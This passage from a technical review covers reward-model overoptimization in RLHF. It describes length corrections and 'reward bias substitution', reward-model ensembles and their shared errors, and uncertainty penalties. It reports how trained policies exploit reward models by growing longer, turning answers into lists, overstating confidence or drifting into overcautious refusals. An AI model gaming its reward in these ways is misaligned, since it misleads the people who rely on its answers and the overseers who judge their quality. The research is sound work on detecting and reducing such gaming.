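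Suppose three layers with equal initial weights score one partial solution at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and another at 0.63, 0.65 and 0.67. The plain averages are 0.70 and 0.65. With κ = 0.2, the corrected scores are about 0.58 and 0.65, so the second solution now ranks higher. Unlike an increasing curve, this correction can change which answer a developer selects. It works much like a deduction for uncertainty, because the score falls most where the layers disagree.

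Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks of questions about images, many of them mathematical. The average calibration error fell from 25.7% for a standard process reward model to 18.6%. Average best-of-16 accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, compared with 51.8% for the language model without selection. Removing the shift toward lower scores reduced accuracy by about 0.8 points. These gains are small given that results on a single benchmark often varied by about a point between training runs, but the full method did better than the version without the shift on all four.

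The method is weak at correcting the most important overestimates, which come from the difference between q₁ and q₂. All the layers learn from labels generated by the same language model, so these overestimates tend to appear in every layer and cause little disagreement. The corrected score can never fall below the lowest layer's score, so if the layers give 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82 when the true success rate is 0.3, the correction barely helps. The researchers used the corrected scores only to select among finished answers, not to train a policy.

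### Correcting for length

Corrections most often target length because it is easy to measure and reward models often give long answers higher scores. Huang and colleagues' 2025 post-hoc method fits a smooth curve from length to score over a whole dataset and subtracts it, so that length no longer predicts the score in that dataset. But best-of-n and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt, and this fit mixes differences between answers with differences between prompts.

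Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on length. It scores two answers to one prompt, of 100 and 200 words, at 1 each, and two answers to another prompt, of 400 and 500 words, at 4 each. A straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.9 points per hundred words. After subtracting it, the longer answer to each prompt scores 0.9 points lower than the shorter one, so the correction has created a bias against length. The 3-point difference between the prompts may be only the arbitrary constant. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the line avoids this mistake and gives a slope of zero here.

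Lamparth and colleagues found this problem in practice. They drew 64 answers per prompt from a small language model and used five reward models, with and without correction, to pick the best one. The curve method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across all of AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, but among answers to the same prompt the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12.

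They tested a second method, which finds the direction in the reward model's internal features that separates long from short answers to the same prompt and removes it. The table shows results on AlpacaEval. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the answer chosen after correction to the one chosen before it, adjusted for length, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | After the curve | After removing the direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
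|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

For three of the five reward models, the curve turned a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones. On grade-school math problems, it left all five favoring longer answers, and the accuracy of the answers chosen by Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The second method did better overall, but it also made Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 worse on AlpacaEval. That model already slightly preferred short answers, so it had little bias toward length to remove.

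The comparison is not quite neutral, because three of the five researchers had helped develop the second method, and the team used the curve method at a standard setting without tuning it for each reward model. The correlations within prompts are stronger evidence than the win rates, because the effects on win rates are mostly small and the adjusted win rate still depends somewhat on length.

### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

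A length correction can work as intended and still do harm elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against a frozen Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and repeated each setting with four random seeds. They tested the policies on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on trivia questions (TriviaQA), where each policy also had to state its confidence in its answer.

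| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 26% | 25% | 30% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but at the stronger setting trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. Stated confidence also became less informative. A correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one about 72% of the time without the penalty and about 65% of the time with the stronger penalty. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

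The researchers call the result reward bias substitution. In their account, when the policy can no longer raise its score through length, it shifts to another feature that the reward model overrates. Expressed confidence is a plausible candidate because earlier studies found that reward models favor confident answers and penalize hedged ones, and because hedging makes answers longer.

The harm is clearer than this explanation. Average confidence exceeded trivia accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 with the stronger penalty. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 additional points, and higher confidence for only 4. The experiment did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, or whether the policies refused more questions. The accuracy figure also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers one policy,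 one reward model and one training dataset.

It is also hard to predict which bias will grow. When Miao and colleagues re-examined a similar penalty in 2025, the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals. Another candidate is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers by eight language models to people Reddit users judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favor them. But the penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy in the GRPO experiment.

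### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark score computed on a fixed set of answers can always reveal the damage before training, even if it is computed with access to the answers' true quality.

The proof uses an example with three features, such as length, confidence and quality. The reward model's score is their sum, and the correction removes length. The features are uncorrelated on the test set. In the reference policy's answers, they are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and length has correlation ρ_c with confidence and ρ_q with quality. Training with a KL penalty then shifts each feature's average by that feature's covariance with the score, divided by τ. Removing length from the score therefore changes average confidence by −ρ_c/τ and average quality by −ρ_q/τ.

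The table shows four reference policies with τ = 1. One correlation has the opposite sign from its sign in the original proof, so that confidence rises as it did in the experiment.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but another bias grows |
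| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four rows, so the benchmark results are too. The outcome depends on how features occur together in the answers of the policy that developers later train, and the test set contains no information about that.

The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. It also assumes that the test answers differ from the reference policy's own. If developers test on the reference policy's answers and know τ, they can weight each answer by e^(score/τ) to estimate what the optimized policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the reference policy rarely gives, which is also when overoptimization is most likely. Benchmarks can still roughly predict the results of optimization. Wen and colleagues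 tested ten reward models and found that benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results.

Few developers of corrections have looked for substitution. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had enough evidence to rule it out. Five of the methods lowered true quality in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the method. Twelve others improved an optimized policy's answers, but their developers did not report a full set of other biases. The remaining thirteen had no measurements of how the correction affected the quality of a policy's answers. No study in the survey measured the optimized policy's confidence.

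The proposed remedy is to optimize a policy against the reward model before and after the correction, by best-of-n or a short training run, and compare the two sets of answers on true quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should repeat the test with a second reference policy from a different model family. A second proof shows that these measurements are enough to tell the four outcomes apart, but this is true almost by definition, because the outcomes are defined by changes in quality and in the other biases. The definition also counts any change in another bias as substitution, even a welcome decrease.

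If quality falls, Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying partial corrections, such as subtracting a quarter or half of the estimated effect of length. If one improves on the uncorrected reward model, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removes something that made answers better. They also recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction. In one of their examples, removing a feature raises the standard deviation from 1.12 to 1.41, which by itself weakens the KL penalty as much as cutting τ by a fifth.

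All this takes more work than fitting a formula. It requires at least two optimization runs and a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's errors, usually new human judgments of the optimized answers. Even then, the test covers only the biases that developers chose to measure.

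## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble of reward models can reduce errors that developers have not diagnosed, whereas they can correct a score for length only once they know that length distorts it. To build an ensemble, developers train several reward models for the same job, score every answer with all of them, and combine the scores. This reduces errors that differ between the models, but not errors that all the models make.

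### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose k reward models give an answer the scores r₁ to r_k. Developers usually combine them in one of these ways:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = lowest of r₁, …, r_k

penalized mean = mean − λ × variance, where the variance is the average of (rᵢ − mean)².

The constant λ sets the size of the deduction for disagreement. In the invented example below, five models score three answers to one prompt, and λ is 0.5.

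| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 7.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| C | 1 | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The fifth model overrates B by 6 points, an individual error large enough to put B ahead of A under the mean but not under the minimum or the penalized mean. All five models share the error of overrating C by about 2 points, and C wins under every rule.

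The cautious rules also have drawbacks. Under the minimum, a good answer gets a low score if even one model wrongly scores it low. Developers also have to shift the models' scores to a common zero point before using either the minimum or the penalized mean.

### Five models that differ by seed

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three rules by recreating Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled which was better. Human raters often disagree, so the researchers also made a version with 25% of the labels wrong.

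Five reward models were trained on the same data with the same settings and differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Most experiments used models with 44 million parameters. Best-of-n used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, a KL distance of about 8.4, and PPO trained other policies for 3,000 steps.

In best-of-n sampling, using the ensemble's mean, minimum, or penalized mean each raised the final gold score above the average for single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean still led the gold score to peak and then decline, but optimizing the minimum or the penalized mean did not.

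A percentage gain depends on where zero falls on the gold scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, answers chosen by the ensembles beat those chosen by a single model about 58% of the time, whichever ensemble rule the researchers used. With larger reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the penalized mean.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalized mean reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without a noticeable loss in gold score, even in a longer run of 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved far less. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty only stops the policy earlier on the same curve, which fits this result, but an ensemble can raise the curve.

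With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold while PPO maximized their mean, so the policy was exploiting the mean by moving toward answers that only some of the models overrated. When PPO maximized the penalized mean, the variance grew by about 20%.

The sample answers are a useful check on these scores. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated many times that it was a major hub. The policy trained on the ensemble's penalized mean repeated itself less, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 14 miles south of downtown.

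Going from three models to four helped noticeably, while adding a fifth helped little. An ensemble also spares developers from having to pick a single reward model, which they have no good way to do. In one comparison, the reward model with the worst loss on held-out data resisted overoptimization, while others with lower losses did not.

### Seeds before and after pretraining

In Coste and colleagues' experiment, all the reward models started from the same pretrained language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, researchers at Google tested whether this shared origin limits an ensemble. They pretrained T5 language models in three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, with five random seeds per size. The seed determined the initial weights and which text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

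The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with the article. The first two used human preference data. For the third, the reward models were trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about which summary was best. The largest ones picked the better Reddit summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points between models. When two of these models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they made the same choice 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they did not.

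Reward models with the same pretraining also failed to detect some of each other's errors. In best-of-64 sampling, the average score from the reward model used to select summaries rose by 2.21 points. The gain was 1.96 points when measured by models with the same pretraining seed, and only 1.68 when measured by models with a different one. Same-seed models therefore detected less than half of the exaggeration that different-seed models did. The two reward models that Bai and colleagues compared also had the same pretraining, so the gap between their scores probably understated the overoptimization.

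The researchers built ensembles of five reward models from either group and compared them with single models. The table shows the results for the largest reward models. The win rate is how often an even larger reward model, a standard T5 design with 11 billion parameters, preferred the selected answer to an unselected one. Here the researchers deducted the standard deviation, not the variance.

| Scorer | Combination rule | Reddit summaries, best-of-64 | Assistant answers, best-of-32 |
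|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | – | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | Mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | Minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds | Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds | Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five pretraining seeds | Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

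The source of the ensemble's diversity mattered more for the summaries than the combination rule did. The plain mean did at least as well as the cautious rules, except on summaries with smaller reward models, where the cautious rules did slightly better.

Both kinds of ensemble showed their limits in reinforcement learning. The next table shows the large reward model's average score for assistant policies trained on the mean score of the smallest reward models. A weaker KL penalty allows more optimization.

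| Scorer | KL penalty 0.1 | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Quality eventually fell with all three scorers, but with the ensemble that used different pretraining seeds, it fell only after more optimization and by much less. With the largest reward models, that ensemble's score was still rising at a penalty of 0.01, the weakest tested.

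### Failures that every member shared

The average scores hide what happened to the text. The researchers found five habits that policies acquired even when they trained on ensembles with different pretraining seeds:

- Assistant policies turned answers into lists. The share of answers in list form rose to about 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a summary had in common with the post also doubled.
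- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- These news summaries also left out numbers, which makes a summary safer but less informative.

Policies trained on the individual members showed the same tendencies, so averaging across the ensemble could not remove them. The tendency toward lists is the most surprising, because lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. A developer who searched the labels for a bias toward lists would have found none.

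*Helping or Herding?* offers an explanation. The models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases that resemble their training data. Optimization moves the policy far from that data, where the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their disagreement then stays low where their scores are least reliable.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization, while *Helping or Herding?* concludes that ensembles only reduce it. Much of the difference comes from what each experiment could detect.

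In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both supplied the labels and graded the results. If it had scored lists as highly as the small reward models did, the experiment would have counted lists as quality. The labeling errors were also random, whereas hurried human raters may all favor the longer or more confident answer. Random errors mainly add noise to the fitted models, and averaging is good at removing noise.

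The Google researchers used human preferences for two of their tasks and examined the policies' text directly. They also used the language model PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, as a second evaluator. Its ratings showed more overoptimization than those of the large T5 reward model, which had been trained on that data. An evaluator can evidently miss errors that it shares with the ensemble.

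The amount of training also differed. The Google researchers trained a separate policy close to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty. Coste and colleagues tracked the score during a run, when a policy may not yet have found the best exploit available at its KL distance.

The findings are compatible if cautious rules mainly reduce errors specific to individual ensemble members. Such errors should be large with noisy labels and small reward models, and both studies found an advantage for cautious rules under those conditions. The rules cannot correct for a preference that every member shares. Neither study had people judge the optimized answers, so it is unknown how large the remaining error would be by human judgment.

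### The arithmetic of shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection an ensemble's mean can give. In the simplest version of their model, reward model j gives an answer the score

true quality + c + uⱼ,

where c is the shared error and uⱼ is the individual error of model j. All these errors average zero over the policy's answers and are independent of each other. If every model's total error has variance σ², the correlation between two models' errors is ρ = Var(c) / σ². The error of the mean of J models then has the variance

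Var(c) + Var(u) / J = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

A mean of independent models would have an error variance of σ² divided by their number. The J correlated models are therefore worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With J = 5 and ρ = 0.6, this is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more models hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here.

To connect this with selection, the researchers bound the error of the winner in a search over K answers. Let z₁ to z_K be the errors of the combined score, with variance v, and assume their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For any positive t, e^(t × largest z) is at most the sum of all the e^(t × z), whose expected value is at most K × e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

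expected largest error ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The winner's error is at most the largest error, so it satisfies the same bound.

For best-of-16, a single model with an error variance of 1 has a bound of 2.35. Five models with ρ = 0.6 have v = 0.68, which lowers the bound only to 1.94. The table also gives the winner's expected error and quality from the earlier regression formula, assuming normally distributed quality and errors and a quality variance of 1.

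| Ensemble | Effective number | Bound on winner's error | Winner's expected error | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model | 1 | 2.35 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 models, ρ = 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.94 | 0.93 | 1.36 |
| Unlimited models, ρ = 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.82 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| 5 models, ρ = 0 | 5 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 1.61 |

An ensemble of five independent models outperforms one of any size whose models have a correlation of 0.6. A developer who can train five models therefore gains more from making them different than from adding more of the same kind. The models could differ in pretraining, architecture or, if developers collect labels repeatedly, the round of human judgments used to train them.

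Afrin and Shihab also bound the loss in quality compared with the best of the K answers. If the winner is worse than another answer, its error must exceed that answer's error by at least the difference in quality. The expected loss is therefore at most the expected gap between the largest and smallest errors, which is at most 2√(2v log K).

These bounds suit best-of-n better than policy training. They still hold when the search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors continue to average zero and have light tails after each step. Training can violate this condition by moving the policy toward answers that the whole ensemble overrates.

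### What the scores alone cannot reveal

The average disagreement among the models, measured by the variance of their scores, is

σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1) / J.

In the example with ρ = 0.6, disagreement is 0.32 and the error variance of the mean is 0.68. With ρ = 0, disagreement rises to 0.8 and the error variance falls to 0.2. Among equally accurate models, more disagreement thus means a more reliable average, so a developer who chose the ensemble whose members agreed most would choose the worse one.

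Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error. If all five models give list answers one extra point, lists may really be one point better, or they may be no better and all five models may overrate them. Both cases produce the same scores, and so the same disagreement among the models. In general, adding any function of the answer to true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Separating true quality from shared error therefore requires outside information or an additional assumption.

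The obvious source of outside information is a better judge whose ratings stand in for true quality. If this judge makes random errors with variance τ², subtracting its rating from each model's score puts the same error into all the differences. This error can't be distinguished from one the ensemble shares, so it inflates the estimated error variance of the ensemble mean by τ².

Two reference standards can solve this problem. Let e be the error of the ensemble's mean, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the two standards. The ensemble's apparent errors against the two standards are e − η₁ and e − η₂. If e, η₁ and η₂ are independent, the covariance of the apparent errors is the variance of e, because the other terms are zero.

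In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, one standard with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such standards gave 0.623. The simulation made the errors independent, which is hard to achieve with real judges. If both standards overrate lists as much as the ensemble does, that error cancels out of both differences, so the method misses it completely. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend standards that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a judge, rather than two related language models.

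### How many models real ensembles are worth

Afrin and Shihab tested up to five open reward models, three of which were versions of DeBERTa, an older design. An ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models when measured against a sixth reward model that stood in for true quality. This figure could be too low, because the sixth model's own random errors look like errors shared by the ensemble's members, or too high, because any errors the sixth model has in common with the ensemble go undetected.

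The ensemble of four models reduced score inflation more than it improved the choice of answer. In best-of-32 sampling with two small policies, the amount by which the selected answer's score overstated its quality was 33% and 46% lower than with one DeBERTa model, but the loss in quality relative to the best available answer was only 10% and 16% lower. The ensemble included a larger and newer kind of model, so the number of models alone may not explain these gains.

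A cleaner test compared every possible ensemble of the five models on 120 math problems with an answer key. A weak policy wrote 32 answers to each problem. The full ensemble's mean chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single model. The minimum, the penalized mean and a weighting based on the models' error covariances each reached 10.8%, while the single model that had looked best on other data reached 7.5%. The differences between these four results and the mean's 10.0% could be due to chance. Only 3% of the policy's answers were correct, so the test had little power to distinguish between the rules.

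The researchers have confirmed the correction with two standards only on simulated data. When they compared two real reward models from different families as candidate standards, the rank correlation between the scores was 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. So at least one of the models was a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a standard. They also derived a guaranteed limit on the winner's error from measured data. With 80 math problems, this limit was no tighter than the one already set by the range of the scale. A useful guarantee would have needed about 100,000 pairs of answers.

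Larger studies of language-model judges confirm that a panel can be worth far fewer independent votes than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers from a benchmark. The majority-vote column counts ties as wrong.

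| Panel | Members | Average accuracy of a member | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models, direct comparison | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The six frontier models and the five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

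The three frontier models from different companies made fewer errors than the small open models, but their errors were more strongly correlated. All three erred together at 7.7 times the rate that independent errors would produce. Using judges from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee independence. Differences in training seed help even less. When a panel already included a judge that the researchers had trained, adding a copy trained with another seed raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

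The effective number of independent votes doesn't measure how accurate the members are. The mixed panel had the highest effective number, but the three strongest judges were right more often. On a second dataset, about safe answers, the frontier models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, and the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%. Diversity helps when the additional members are not much less accurate than the rest.

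The average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting rule. Their procedure selected the plain majority vote on all eight outside datasets on factual accuracy.

### Cheaper ensembles

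Five full reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one, which is a serious burden when a policy produces millions of answers. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained one network with three output layers, or heads, and used the lowest of the three scores. Only the small heads are separate, so each additional member needs almost no extra memory or computation.

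They trained policies with PPO against 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, using a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The model with three heads avoided much of the decline and did about as well as three separate reward models, but needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

This is encouraging, but the full ensemble was a weak benchmark. It had only three members, all with the same pretraining, and Coste and colleagues had found that a fourth helped. Heads on one network also share the same internal features, so they can all rely on any false cue in those features. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles worked better against overoptimization when each member had its own low-rank adapters (small sets of trainable weights added throughout the network) instead of only its own head.

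Weight averaging combines several reward models into one, so only one model has to be run. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, using different settings, data orders and starting checkpoints, and then averaged their weights. This works because the shared pretrained model keeps the fine-tuned networks similar enough that models with weights between theirs are also good reward models. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually produces a network that doesn't work.

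Weight averaging can filter out errors specific to individual training runs more strongly than score averaging does. In a simplified model, suppose a fraction p of the runs learns a feature. Averaging the scores multiplies the feature's contribution by p, but averaging the weights multiplies it by p², because the feature depends on two layers and is scaled by p in each. With weight averaging, a feature that 90% of the runs learn therefore keeps 81% of its contribution, while one that 20% learn keeps only 4%. In an experiment with 25% of the labels reversed, weight averaging reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than score averaging and was slightly more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

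On Reddit summaries, a policy trained against an averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The judge was the same language model that had labeled the training data, so the test could not detect that model's biases. To save resources, the researchers compared weight averaging with score averaging only for ensembles of two.

Overoptimization still occurred, but later. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline further without raising the peak, possibly because the four additional models were less accurate. A feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight, so this method cannot remove shared errors either. The models must also start from the same pretrained model, which rules out varying the pretraining seed, the approach that worked best in *Helping or Herding?*.

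## Penalties on uncertain scores

Weight averaging gives a single score for each answer, so developers no longer see where the original reward models disagreed. An uncertainty penalty uses that disagreement, or another estimate of how far off a score may be, to deduct more from less certain scores.

The regression formula for the winner of a selection gives a reason to treat uncertain scores differently. Suppose quality averages 0 and has a variance of 1. An answer that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 2/1.25, or 1.6. An answer that scores 3 with an error variance of 3 has an expected quality of 3/4, or 0.75, so selecting by raw score would pick the answer with the lower expected quality.

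That formula pulls every score toward the average, so an uncertain score of −3 would rise to −0.75. A penalty is more cautious because it lowers uncertain scores even when they are already below average.

### How large the deduction should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a deduction from a worst-case argument. They replace an answer's single score with a distribution p of possible scores r. With an ensemble of five reward models, p gives each model's score a probability of 1/5. An imaginary opponent may swap p for another distribution Q to make the answer look bad, but has to pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

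effective reward = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)].

To find it, let C be E[exp(−r/β)], where the average is taken under p, and let Q\*(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/β) / C. This is a valid distribution that gives low scores extra weight. Because log(Q/Q\*) = log(Q/p) + r/β + log C, averaging under Q and multiplying by β gives

average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p) = β × KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β log C.

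A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The opponent's best choice is therefore Q\*, which leaves

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

The three usual ways to combine an ensemble's scores all follow from this expression. If β is very large, the opponent can't afford to move away from p, and the effective reward is the mean. If β is close to zero, moving is nearly free, so the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the effective reward is the minimum. In between, expanding the expression in powers of 1/β gives

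mean − variance/(2β) + (average cubed deviation from the mean)/(6β²) − …

For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so the effective reward is exactly the penalized mean, with λ = 1/(2β).

The scores from a real ensemble can be far from normally distributed. Suppose four reward models give an answer a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2. The mean is 2 and the variance is 4.

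| β | Exact effective reward | Normal formula, 2 − 4/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −6 |
| 0.01 | −1.98 | −198 |

At β = 1, the opponent puts 97% of the weight on the fifth model, and the normal formula penalizes slightly too little. At β = 0.25, the formula penalizes far too much. It gives −6, but no weighted average of the five scores can be below −2.

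The variance is also hard to estimate. With five models and normally distributed scores, the estimate has a relative standard error of √(2/(5 − 1)), or about 71%. Reducing that to 10% would take 201 models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because the later terms are even harder to estimate. Their variance estimate divides by 4 instead of 5, which raises the variance in the example from 4 to 5 and makes the deductions a quarter larger. Optimization makes this error worse because it favors answers whose disagreement is underestimated by chance.

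They set β equal to τ, the weight of the KL penalty, so that developers have no extra constant to tune, but they acknowledge that the two may differ and report no experiments. With the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, λ would be 50, and an answer on which the models' scores had a standard deviation of just 0.5 would lose 12.5 points. The derivation is more useful for explaining the existing rules than for choosing λ.

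It also shows that a penalty doesn't follow from uncertainty alone. Averaging the optimal policy's weight for an answer, exp(r/τ), over the possible scores r gives an effective reward of τ log E[exp(r/τ)], which is never below the mean score. In the example with τ = 1, it is 2.78. Averaging over uncertainty would therefore favor uncertain answers, and the penalty comes from choosing to guard against the worst case.

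### Ensembles of small adapters

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reduced the resources an ensemble needs by training five members that shared one base model and differed only in their low-rank adapters (LoRA). For a base model with 7 billion parameters, they trained only 1.25% as many weights as the full model has.

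Members built this way tend to be too similar. To make them differ more, the researchers stacked the members' adapter matrices and added a training term that raises the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which is low when the adapters largely repeat one another. With this term, the ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually during policy training. Without it, uncertainty rose steeply early on, while the answers were still good, so it did not separate them well from the overoptimized answers that came later.

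The penalty was proportional to the standard deviation of the five scores and was applied alongside a KL penalty. On Reddit summaries, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter gold model, maximizing the ensemble's mean still led to overoptimization. Adding the uncertainty penalty removed the decline in the gold score across four random seeds. The method also beat ordinary training on assistant answers. However, the gold model in that test had 3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward model it was used to check, although it was trained on more data.

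The ensemble's own score ended lower with the penalty. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the penalty keeps the policy from exploring unfamiliar answers, whether good or bad. They list as a limitation its excessive caution about good answers close to the training data.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

A single reward model can also supply an uncertainty estimate. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, calculate it from the features e that the model's last layer multiplies by its weights to produce a score:

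uncertainty = b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e).

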